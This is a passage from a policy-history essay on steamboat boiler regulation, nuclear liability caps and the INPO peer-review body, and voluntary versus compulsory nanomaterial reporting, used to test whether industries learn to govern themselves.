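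Engineers and pilots on passenger steamers needed a licence, which inspectors renewed each year and could revoke for negligence or lack of skill. Licensed engineers had to point out defects to the inspectors and report serious accidents, and they lost their licences if they didn't. After the Colonel Crossman burned in 1858, killing fourteen people, inspectors found that the engineer had driven the boat with steam from a small, untested auxiliary boiler. They revoked his licence, according to the accident record *1858 — Feb 4, Colonel Crossman boiler explosion, fire, Miss. River*.

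Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, but the money went to the customs collector, and the inspectors drew a government salary. An inspector who took any other payment lost his post. If one board of inspectors refused a boat, no other board could pass it until the owner had fixed the fault. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the local boards. They met at least once a year to agree on rules and could report a negligent board to the Treasury.

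Congress treated its understanding of boilers as incomplete. It required the supervising inspectors to collect statements from experienced people about what caused explosions and how to prevent them, and the Treasury to report the results with proposals for further laws. Some of the Treasury's efforts went badly. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) recounts the dispute over one of its new devices, the Evans safety guard, which he presents as a failure of scientific technology.

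According to Langlois and colleagues, the new law also dropped the presumption of negligence at the owners' request. The text is less clear, since it never mentions the presumption and repeals only earlier provisions that are inconsistent with it. The law made owners fully liable to passengers for harm caused by breaking the Act or by defects the owners knew about.

### Did either Act reduce explosions?

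The historian John G. Burke argued in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) that owners' self-interest had not kept passengers safe, and that as people kept dying, scientists and the public pushed a reluctant Congress to step in and regulate. Langlois and colleagues object that Burke never established that the unregulated system was failing, since travel had risen along with deaths.

They therefore measured explosions on the western rivers against person-miles, counting one for each passenger or crew member carried one mile. Multiplying their yearly rates by their mileage, and comparing the results with the size of the fleet, gives these approximate figures:

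| | 1825–38 | 1839–52 | 1853–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 90 | 151 | 47 |
| Deaths | 940 | 1,560 | 580 |
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 25 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 265 | 92 | 28 |
| Explosions a year per 100,000 tons of steamboats | 18 | 10 | 3 |

The last row uses tonnage as a check on the others, because boats grew more crowded over these years and a fuller boat adds person-miles without making its boilers any safer. Measured by tonnage, the improvement after 1838 looks smaller, but the one after 1852 is almost as large as in the other rows.

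The average explosion rate was lower after each Act, but the rate had been falling since 1825. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they never found a statistically significant effect of the 1838 Act. They did not publish that version of their model, and the yearly figures leave some room for doubt. There were about 23 explosions per billion person-miles from 1833 to 1838, with no sign of a decline, and about 10 over the next six years. But the rate had also been about 10 in 1831 and 1832, before any law existed, so the mid-1830s may just have been bad years.

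The evidence for the 1852 Act is stronger. Explosions per person-mile were about 65 percent lower after it, controlling for the trend, the age of the fleet and crowding. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers moved the assumed date of the change to 1848 or 1850. If the earlier pattern had continued, they projected, about 130 boilers would have burst between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that did. But the gap narrowed with time, and by 1860 the projected rate was less than twice the actual one. Some of the Act's benefit may have come from speeding up improvements that would have happened anyway.

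Several of those improvements had already begun. In the years just before 1852, many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was docked. Glass water gauges that stayed clear became practical around 1850, and wrought iron replaced weaker cast iron at the ends of boilers. The proportion of boats owned by groups of five or more also fell, from 32 percent in 1840 to 14 percent in 1860, and an owner with a larger share had more to gain from supervising the crew. Since the Act required adequate pumps and gauges, nobody can fully separate its effect from that of the new equipment.

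Compliance was also slow at first. Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported that in late 1852 captains, pilots and engineers in St. Louis petitioned for a delay because most boats were not ready. In 1853 the same magazine's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that most steamboats in its own district still did not comply and that inspectors had been "too free and easy" with owners. About five boilers burst on the western rivers that year, down from sixteen in 1852. If western owners were as slow to comply as eastern ones, the new equipment can't explain all of that drop.

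Changes in record-keeping are a less likely explanation for the decline. After 1852 engineers had to report accidents and inspectors had to keep records, which should have made the later counts more complete and the decline look smaller than it was. The death figures are less reliable. For the Pennsylvania, which exploded in 1858, one directory that Langlois and colleagues used lists 20 deaths. The accident record *1858 — Jun 13, Pennsylvania boiler explos./fire, MS River* rejects that number and puts the toll at between 60 and 160, while Scientific American's *Mississippi Explosions* reported at least 250 soon after the explosion. The researchers' total for all of 1858 is about 98.

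### What changed between the two Acts

The 1838 Act failed two of the five conditions for the developmental argument. Its main demand was vague, since owners needed only an inspector's opinion that a boiler was sound, and nobody with skill and independence could act when owners fell short. It also applied to an industry of small partnerships that competed at every landing and had little ability to organise. People could see that a boiler had exploded but usually could not tell why.

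The 1852 Act made the demand definite and created inspectors who could enforce it. The pressure test exposed weak boilers before they burst, and inspectors could summon witnesses to find out why an engineer had failed. But enforcement was still fragile. In an 1853 letter published in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer wrote that the new administration had removed some of the best supervising inspectors. He claimed that two of the replacements could not have stopped a steamer's engines to save their lives.

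Steamboat owners never built a body to police one another, though some engineers had begun to organise. *1848 — Aug 12, Steamer Edward Bates boiler explosion, Miss. River* records that a committee of the St. Louis Association of Steamboat Engineers investigated the explosion. Western owners wanted a government inspection service and supported licences for engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the owners may have hoped to pass on the cost of training, or to stop one another from hiring cheap, unqualified men. If the second motive mattered, the owners understood the problem and wanted it solved, but needed the state to bind their rivals.

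The improvement is therefore hard to credit to owners learning to govern themselves. Inspection continued throughout the years after 1852, so we cannot tell from the figures whether owners would have stayed careful without it. Better knowledge, better pumps and the fear of losing a licence could explain the decline even if owners' judgment never improved.

The industry's mistakes continued to kill passengers under both Acts. The pressure test could make a faulty boiler fail at the wharf instead of on the river, but only if the fault existed on the day of the test and the inspector did his job. In April 1865, thirteen years after the second Act, the Sultana's boiler exploded on the Mississippi above Memphis. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, the explosion and fire killed more than 1,500 of the 2,300 people on board.

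## Nuclear power: a cap on liability, then policing by peers

Steamboat owners faced lawsuits from the beginning but were often too poor to pay damages. In September 1957, three months before the first full-scale American nuclear power station began producing electricity, Congress capped the damages anyone could owe the public for a reactor accident.

Nuclear companies still had to answer to the government in other ways. Since 1954 they have needed a federal licence to build or run a reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission, which also had to promote nuclear power, issued the licences until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

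### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the mid-1950s hardly any reactors existed, so insurers had little evidence of how often they failed. Together the insurers offered at most $60 million of cover for each plant. A 1957 government study estimated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, so an electric utility that built a reactor risked everything it owned. Manufacturers faced a similar risk from plants they no longer controlled, because injured people could sue the company that designed the reactor. Both groups told Congress they would not build without protection.

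The Price-Anderson Act capped liability for nuclear accidents, and both houses of Congress passed it with little controversy, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. Each plant's operator had to buy all the private insurance it could get, and the government would pay up to $500 million more, for a total of $560 million. Victims had no claim against anybody for damages above that total, though Congress could vote to help them.

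In return, victims got an easier way to claim compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that after a severe release of radiation, a plant's owners must give up most of their legal defences, so its neighbours don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The owners also take on all the liability, including the manufacturers'. The result is close to strict liability with a cap, the combination that gave Norvik, the battery company, too little reason to buy gas sensors.

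A White House memorandum in the Ford Presidential Library (1975) describes the Act's 1975 amendments as a gradual transfer of the government's share to private sources. Congress made the transfer through pooled premiums, the Act's most unusual feature. If an accident costs more than the insurance on the plant where it happens, the owners of every large reactor in the country pay towards the rest. Lawyers call these payments "retrospective premiums" because owners owe them only after an accident.

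In 1978 the pool had 63 plants, which would have paid $5 million each, according to a Supreme Court opinion that Leagle reproduces. As the industry grew, the pool replaced the government's share altogether.

| | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance on the plant | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million |
| Pooled premiums from all operators | None | $315 million | $15.8 billion |
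| Federal government | $500 million | $105 million | None |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

Much of the increase came in 1988, when Congress raised the limit from $720 million to $7.2 billion, according to the encyclopedia entry *Price-Anderson Act (1957)*. After an accident, owners now owe up to $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the pool, or about $166 million with a surcharge. But they don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims could wait almost seven years for the full sum. If the damage exceeded the limit, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest and where to find the money.

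Congress meant the original Act to help a young industry get started and gave it a ten-year term. It has since extended the Act repeatedly, most recently in 2024. The NRC can now offer the same protection to new reactors until the end of 2065, 108 years after the Act became law.

### Is the cap a subsidy, and does it weaken care?

People living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas argued that the cap was unconstitutional. A federal district court agreed in 1977. It found a real probability that an accident would do more than $560 million of damage, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter. The Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later. It thought Congress could reasonably use a cap to encourage private nuclear power, and that a guaranteed fund, with a promise of further action if the fund ran out, was a fair substitute for the right to sue.

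The ruling did not settle whether the cap is a subsidy. Critics say it is, because operators don't have to pay to insure against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends almost entirely on how likely those accidents are. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion more than the industry would have to pay. If the chance is one in 100,000 per reactor each year, the cap is worth $840,000 a year to a reactor's owner. At one in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million. No American accident has come near the limit, so the record is little help in choosing between these figures.

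Another problem with the pool is that it charges careful and careless operators the same. If an accident did $5.25 billion of harm, insurance on the plant would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would share the rest, at $50 million per reactor. The owner of the failed reactor would pay no more into the pool for it than another owner would pay for a well-run reactor. If it owned only one reactor, it would bear about 1 percent of the harm it had done to the public.

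In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an article about whether insurers could make frontier AI safer, Trout (2025) explains that insurance moves the cost of an accident away from the company that can prevent it. Insurance therefore reduces harm overall only if the insurer makes up for this, for example by inspecting its customers, charging the riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. A pool that divides the bill equally does none of these things.

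On the other hand, an operator has much more to lose than its share of the public's claims. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led to claims of about $71 million, which the first layer of insurance covered, but it also destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months. Removing the cap also would not make a company able to pay. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. A utility worth $10 billion could not pay that much, with or without a cap. The cap for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, far more than victims could collect from most single companies.

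So the cap is a subsidy, but victims of a very large accident might well receive less without it. The cap probably does little to make operators less careful about ordinary accidents, since an owner can lose its plant in one. The pool also gave each operator a reason to worry about how the others ran their reactors, though at $5 million a reactor in the 1970s it wasn't a strong one. The pool didn't give operators the right to inspect each other's plants, and for the first four years they didn't set up an organization to do so.

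### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the reactor's pressure and stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The plant contained the accident, and Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, describes its health effects as very minor.

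Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had also cut back the water, but they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had made both reactors wanted to send new instructions to all its customers, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The industry had the knowledge it needed to prevent the accident, but no reliable way to get it to the people in the control room.

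By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread lessons among them. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO. He describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and credits INPO with much of the change that followed. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at one utility could turn the public and the government against all of them.

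INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two. The team includes people who run reactors at other companies and so know what good work looks like. They watch crews on shift, compare what they see with INPO's written standards, and report their findings to the chief executive at an "exit meeting". INPO then rates the plant. In the 1980s ratings ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and plants with poor ratings got extra visits to check on their progress.

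INPO keeps these ratings from the public but has used them to embarrass executives in front of their peers. Rees describes an annual meeting where chief executives saw INPO's ratings of every company's plants. An executive with a bad rating had to sit among colleagues who knew that his carelessness could make them lose their own reactors. Pettit's teenager has a similar motive for keeping his party under control.

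The utilities also had a financial reason to do well in INPO's evaluations. They own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. NEIL required them to share INPO's evaluation reports, and it has used the ratings in setting premiums. Unlike the Price-Anderson pool, this insurance therefore distinguishes between good and bad operators.

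Above all, operators knew that the NRC could fine them or close their plants. INPO could do neither.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of this system took place at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. John Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

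In December 1984, INPO's inspectors had found clear signs of decline. They told the company's leaders that managers were unwilling to confront poor work and that plant staff doubted head office would support them if they did. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a small team back to check on progress. He found the company's management defensive. In the autumn of 1986 INPO saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

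The NRC was also losing patience. In June 1986 it issued a $200,000 fine for repeated errors by the plant's operators, which it thought reflected complacency. Later that year Philadelphia Electric brought in six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The crews resented them. The engineers told the company's managers how the crews were behaving, and when nothing improved, they told the NRC.

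On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping at the controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that they had been doing so for at least five months, so the sleeping had begun by about the time INPO raised the plant's rating. Later, people the company interviewed described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

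Philadelphia Electric treated this as a problem with the operators, but INPO blamed the company's leaders. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that the improvements probably wouldn't last. The NRC did not accept the company's explanation either, and in September INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. When INPO presented its findings in October, Philadelphia Electric's chief executive asked why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

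In his letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked Philadelphia Electric to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. About three weeks later Austin resigned, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In 1989 the NRC allowed the plant to restart. NRC staff had concluded that the company's changes dealt with the root causes, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

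INPO identified the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown, but until then it could only try to persuade people who didn't want to listen. The NRC could close the plant, but it found out about the sleeping operators from a tip. After the shutdown, INPO's criticism carried more weight, and it went further than the NRC's order by aiming at the people in charge. The cost of the shutdown may also have helped. Three Mile Island Alert puts the company's reported loss at $58 million by January 1988, many times the $1.25 million fine the NRC later proposed.

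### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran much more smoothly after 1979. One common measure is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which safety systems stop a reactor because something has gone wrong. By the industry's own count, a typical reactor had about seven in 1980, fewer than two in 1990 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. Reactors also spent more time running. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000.

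It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to training, control rooms and emergency equipment, and set up a separate enforcement office. These reforms began at about the same time as INPO and applied to the same plants, so no group of reactors had one without the other. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture back further, to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants.

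Later improvements have other possible causes. Several troubled plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the average for those that remained. Many states also began to let markets set the price of electricity, so the owner of an idle reactor lost sales. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that market pricing and the sale of plants to larger companies were associated with a rise of about 10 percent in operating performance. These two changes can explain part of the later improvement, but not the gains of the 1980s.

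Shutdown counts are also a limited measure of safety. Most unplanned shutdowns do no harm, and operators can avoid some by adjusting the settings that trigger them. The public cares more about meltdowns, which are too rare to measure well. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without one. If the true chance were one in 1,500 per reactor each year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of a record that good. At that rate, a fleet of 95 reactors would have a meltdown every 16 years on average.

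A near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002 suggests some caution. Workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The damage had developed over years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it.

### Secrecy and capture

INPO's defenders argue that people speak more freely when their answers won't be made public. When an operator admits a mistake to its peers, they may avoid repeating it. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 1992, when it let the NRC withhold from the public safety reports that INPO had provided voluntarily.

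But the people living near Peach Bottom also had an interest in knowing that INPO had given it the worst possible rating. If they had known, they might have put pressure on Philadelphia Electric more than a year before the shutdown. Outsiders also can't easily check INPO's ratings, which matters because its members fund it and it could become too lenient with them. At Peach Bottom it became harsher, which is encouraging, but the case may not be typical, since it is well known partly because the plant was such an embarrassment.

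The other danger is that the NRC will rely on INPO and stop checking for itself. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, found that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still missing at 62 or more plants. The NRC had declared some of the underlying problems resolved as early as 1978.

In March 2026 Nilsen reported that NRC officials wanted to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, including a 56 percent cut for emergency preparedness. One official said operators had largely taken control of these matters themselves and inspectors now found little. An inspector replied that he and his colleagues had found significant faults that the plants had missed. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the agency, pointed to Fukushima, where the Japanese authorities had in effect let the operator inspect itself.

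The NRC revised its inspection programme soon afterwards. In *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*, Senator Capito (2026) counted the revision as a success that would save staff and money. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released in September, senators who supported a more efficient NRC doubted whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of its changes on safety.

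The cuts could eventually help show whether operators have learned to govern themselves or have only been afraid of the NRC. But INPO will still monitor them, and NRC officials said the inspectors permanently stationed at each plant would stay, so continued good performance would not prove much about what operators would do without oversight.

### How far the case supports the developmental argument

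Nuclear power is the best historical support for the developmental argument, mainly because of how the utilities responded to blame in 1979. The public blamed the whole industry for an accident at one plant, and companies that had never had a serious accident responded by creating a body to watch one another. Pettit suggests that blame can have this effect on a loose association. Steamboat owners had far more accidents but never created such a body.

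INPO also did more than help its members avoid penalties. In 1987 it criticised a recovery plan that it thought might satisfy the NRC, because it did not believe the company had changed. An organisation that cared only about keeping the regulator away would have had little reason to object.

But the utilities had several advantages that a younger industry may lack. There were only a few dozen, and most were local monopolies that could pass costs on to customers. A utility that shared a safety lesson with another, or shut a reactor for repairs, did not lose customers to a rival, as a steamboat owner did when he waited at a landing. The utilities also employed trained engineers, and the NRC was ready to act against any company that ignored INPO.

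The utilities were not beginners either. Commercial nuclear power was about twenty years old in 1979, and companies had needed licences from the start. In Pettit's terms, the industry was closer to the teenager hosting a party than to the small child, and it began to police itself only after the accident at Three Mile Island. The case therefore supports the claim that blame can make an industry organise, but it is weak evidence on whether earlier blame would have worked. In 1957, unlimited liability might have made the utilities set up something like INPO, or it might have stopped them from building reactors at all.

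The accident also did unusually little harm for its severity. Half the core melted, but a strong concrete building around the reactor held in nearly all the radioactive material, and the rest of the industry survived to learn from it. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl seven years later had no such building. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the Soviet authorities had to move more than 100,000 people from their homes that year.

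## Nanomaterials: voluntary and compulsory reporting compared

The NRC could name every power reactor in the United States and the company that ran it. In the mid-2000s no government had a similar list for engineered nanomaterials, which are substances that companies deliberately make in particles or structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across. A human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres thick. Companies were already using nanomaterials in paint, clothing and sunscreen, but officials didn't know which nanomaterials were being sold, who made them or in what quantity.

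A familiar substance can behave differently at this size. Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in most paint, but very fine particles of it look almost clear on the skin while still blocking ultraviolet light. Smaller size might also make a material harmful, for example if the particles travel deeper into the lungs. To judge that risk, a regulator needs to know how toxic the material is and how many people come into contact with it. Defra, Britain's environment ministry, said it had very little evidence about the risks and so could not easily tell how far its existing controls covered them.

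American law requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it sells a new chemical, but the EPA decides whether a chemical is new by its molecules, not by the size of its particles. Silver in 20-nanometre particles is still silver, so a company could start selling it without notifying the EPA. Carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon, did count as new, but some manufacturers misunderstood this, and the EPA had to publish a clarifying notice in October 2008.

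### Asking for volunteers

Defra opened its Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006 and ran it for two years. The scheme invited companies and universities to send in what they knew about the properties and toxicity of the nanomaterials they worked with. edie's *Defra seeks to clear up tiny problem* pointed out at the launch that nobody had to reply. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* reported that the minister, Lord Rooker, called it "critical" that as many organisations as possible take part, and that the chairman of the industry's trade association welcomed the scheme.

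Bergeson (2007) reported in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* that Defra had six submissions by April 2007 and believed more were coming. The total reached nine that December and stayed there for months. The scheme ended with eleven, nine from industry and two from universities (CSEP Library, 2009).

The EPA put more work into its own version, the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which it launched in January 2008 after two and a half years of meetings and consultations. In the basic part, the EPA asked companies to send information they already had about a material's properties, hazards and uses, how people might be exposed to it, and how the companies controlled the risks. In a second part, it asked them to sponsor new tests. The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the programme at more than 30 meetings.

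By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and associations had sent EPA information on 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to help with testing, and few of the submissions included any study of toxicity. In its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), EPA called the programme successful so far, but estimated that about 90 percent of the different nanomaterials probably on sale had not been reported.

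That estimate is rough. The EPA compared the submissions with two private lists, a catalogue of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of 606 consumer products whose makers appeared to claim they contained nanomaterials. The catalogue mixed research samples with commercial goods, and nobody had checked the claims in the inventory. The law in question didn't cover some of the products, such as cosmetics. But the inventory probably missed products whose makers didn't advertise their nanomaterials. The gap looks smaller if we count chemicals instead of individual materials, but it is still large. The EPA found 91 existing chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form, and the submissions covered 28 of them.

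### Why so few companies answered

Companies that did not report did not have to say why, so their reasons are partly guesswork. Protecting trade secrets was probably one, since a company that answered in full would have told the government what its material contained and how it was made. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the EPA let companies mark information as confidential, and many participants did.

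Volunteering could also get a company into trouble. When the EPA read the submissions, it noticed 18 materials that might count as new chemicals, although some were still at the research stage. Technology Law Source (2009), a legal blog, remarked that several companies should be relieved by the report's disclaimer that it was not official policy. The EPA did follow up with several companies that should have notified it about their nanotubes and similar materials, an omission it might not have noticed if they had not volunteered.

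Even companies that had broken no rule had little reason to come forward. Both governments said they would use the answers to decide what controls to introduce. A company that sent in a worrying toxicity study might bring regulation on its own product, while a rival that sent nothing faced no penalty. Careful steamboat owners had a similar problem when they lost time at the landings to careless competitors. In Britain, companies may also have been unsure what the government wanted. Technology Law Source (2008) reported that by May 2008 Defra was recommending that the scheme state its aims and data requirements more clearly.

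### The case for voluntary reporting

The EPA's best argument for its programme was that it could not otherwise have obtained so much information in less than a year. Volunteers told it how they protected their workers, and described materials that were still in the laboratory. Their submissions covered 12 of the 14 materials that the OECD had chosen for international safety testing, so the programme had not missed the best-known ones.

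Another argument is that people tell a regulator more when they trust it, which is the idea behind confidential reporting by pilots. The argument is reasonable, but the EPA's programme was a poor test of it, because a company that came forward could be held accountable for a notice it had failed to file.

Voluntary schemes should also cost less, but in this case most of the saving went to companies that didn't answer. The EPA later estimated that a compulsory report took a company about 107 hours and cost it about $7,700. Both schemes covered only information that companies had or could reasonably find, so a volunteer that answered as fully would have done much the same work.

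The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had supported the British scheme on condition that it did not delay research into the risks. A voluntary scheme can delay regulation too. In January 2009 the EPA said it would consider compulsory reporting to fill the gaps, but it did not issue a rule until January 2017. It is unclear how much of that delay the voluntary programme caused.

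### Making companies answer

France made reporting compulsory without first trying a voluntary scheme. Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanoscale substance in a year have had to declare what it is, how much they handled and what it is for. They file these declarations annually in R-Nano, a register that the French health and safety agency ANSES manages.

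More than 930 companies and other organisations, about 670 of them French, filed 3,409 declarations in the first year, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. The number of declarations rose to 10,417 in 2014, the legal news site JD Supra reported. The industry is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so many companies had probably just found out that the law applied to them.

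The 2017 American rule required one report on each material. Companies that had made, imported or processed a nanomaterial in the previous three years had until 14 August 2018 to report it, according to the National Law Review. After that, they normally had to report any new form 135 days before they started making or processing it. The EPA (2017) expected 3,129 reports in the first three years, from 165 manufacturers and 2,186 processors.

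In a 2024 filing, *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, EPA disclosed that only 37 companies had reported since 2017, less than 2 percent of the number it had expected. It received 27 reports in the three years to August 2023.

| | UK scheme | US programme | French register | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | September 2006 | January 2008 | 2013 | August 2017 |
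| Compulsory? | No | No | Yes, every year | Yes, once for each material |
| Who could or had to report | Companies and researchers | Companies and researchers | Makers, importers and distributors of 100 grams a year or more | Makers, importers and processors, except some small ones |
| Response | 11 submissions in two years | 29 companies and associations in just over ten months | More than 930 organisations in the first year | 37 companies in about six years |

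Britain's 11 voluntary submissions and France's 3,409 compulsory declarations don't show how much compulsion increased reporting, because the two countries were counting different things. A British company could describe a material once, while a French maker and each of its distributors may all declare the same powder, and must do so again the next year. The French register also includes powders that industry used long before anyone spoke of nanotechnology, such as carbon black, which tyre makers have added to rubber for about a century.

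Definitions also limit the American rule. It covers only materials that have "unique and novel properties" because of their size, so a company can decide that its product is ordinary and not report it. The EPA also left out nanoparticle clumps larger than 100 nanometres, which France includes. The Environmental Defense Fund (2017), an American campaign group, objected that such clumps often break apart during use or in the environment.

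The two American schemes make a fairer comparison, because the same agency asked for similar information. In less than a year, 29 companies and associations took part in the voluntary scheme, while 37 companies reported under the compulsory one in about six years. The compulsory figure is low partly because companies did not have to report again on materials they had volunteered earlier or had notified as new chemicals since 2005. These exemptions cover roughly 400 materials, far fewer than the 3,129 reports the EPA expected. Its forecast may have been far too high, or many companies may have ignored the rule or never heard of it. In its filing, the EPA replaced the forecast with the actual numbers but did not explain the difference.

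So a legal duty probably helped France get more answers, but it was not the only reason. The French rules also set a simple threshold, required reports every year and covered distributors, whose declarations could reveal a supplier that had not reported.

### What the authorities did with the answers

The French authorities learned things from R-Nano that they could not have learned from volunteers. Companies filed 52,000 reports between 2013 and 2017, covering more than 400,000 tonnes of material a year. But when ANSES reviewed the reports in *Nanomaterials* (2020), it found that 90 percent of the data describing the particles, such as their size and surface area, were unusable. Only 10 percent of the reports gave correct information about how companies used the material. ANSES blamed much of this on the leeway companies received at the start to make reporting easier. It wanted the government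 to end the exemptions and consider a system for checking the data. It also complained that secrecy rules limited what it could share.

The register has still been useful for identifying which companies to ask. In 2014, agriculture, forestry and fishing made up 71.4 percent of declared uses, according to the Food Packaging Forum, but the published figures did not show which products were involved. ANSES later examined the declarations that mentioned pesticides and wrote to the main companies selling them. It found that nearly all the declarations concerned co-formulants, the ingredients added to a pesticide's active substance, and commissioned a study of them.

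Knowing where nanomaterials are does not give researchers access to the people who work with them. Santé publique France, the national public health agency, ran a separate project called EpiNano to follow the health of exposed workers. It ended the project partly because it struggled to recruit workplaces and had no legal means to encourage or compel them to take part.

There is less evidence that the EPA used the reports it received under the 2017 rule. When it was asked on the form for its 2024 filing what actual use it had made of the information, the EPA listed uses it intended to make and named no decision that it had based on a report. It budgeted 236 staff hours a year for the rule, to help companies, process data and review secrecy claims, though EPA scientists may have studied the reports during hours counted elsewhere. In a later filing, *Consolidation of Certain Reporting and Recordkeeping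 under Section 8*, the agency wrote that thousands of products used nanomaterials and that it expected nine reports a year.

### Whether companies learned anything

A company could learn from reporting even if no official reads the report. To fill in the French form properly, it has to measure its particles and find out what its customers do with them. It may discover that none of its staff know. If it then hires someone who can find out, the duty to report has made it better able to judge the risk, which is consistent with the developmental argument.

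The French data suggest that this did not happen often in the first five years. Companies had to describe their materials every year, and most of the descriptions were still useless. ANSES published one figure for the whole period, so the later reports may have been better than the early ones. But companies had little reason to improve their reports while nobody was checking the quality. In terms of the five conditions, the demand was fairly definite, but a bad answer was hard to see and usually had no consequences.

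The companies could not learn much from one another either. INPO's inspectors carried lessons from one nuclear plant to the next, but nanomaterials companies reported to the government, and secrecy rules kept much of what they reported from their competitors. If one company had found that a coating made its particles less toxic, the others would not have learned of it from the register.

Conduct changed most clearly where officials could do more than collect information. French inspectors visiting a plant owned by Toyo Ink, an ink and pigment manufacturer, checked its R-Nano declaration and asked for supporting evidence. They also gave the company two months to study what it could do about nanoparticles that might escape from one of its buildings into the Seine, according to their report on Géorisques, the French government's environmental risk website.

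In the United States, the EPA had similar power over nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals, because it reviewed them before companies could sell them. It had received more than 50 notices for such materials by the end of 2008. Where it saw a possible danger, it restricted how companies could use the material, made them give workers gloves and respirators, limited releases into the environment or required tests. Nanoscale versions of existing chemicals did not go through this review. A company that reported one under the 2017 rule had met the rule's requirements and could keep making the material as before unless the EPA took further action.

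## Internet platforms and passenger spaceflight: two industries excused so that they could mature

Congress capped nuclear companies' liability to get them to build reactors, but it protected two other industries partly so that they would learn to govern themselves. In 1996 it shielded internet services from most lawsuits over what their users post, hoping that the services would police their own sites. In 2004 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft, so that companies could first learn from flights which rules were worth having.

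Both laws rest on the theory that an agent that must answer for every early mistake stops experimenting, or avoids finding out about its mistakes, and so never learns. This theory conflicts with Pettit's developmental argument. Some supporters of proposals to override state AI laws reason similarly. Internet services are a good example in the theory's favor, because American courts once gave them a reason not to look at what they carried.

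### Why a careful service was easier to sue

American libel law distinguishes publishers from distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, can owe damages for a libel even if nobody proves that it knew the statement was there. A distributor, such as a bookshop, can owe damages only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel.

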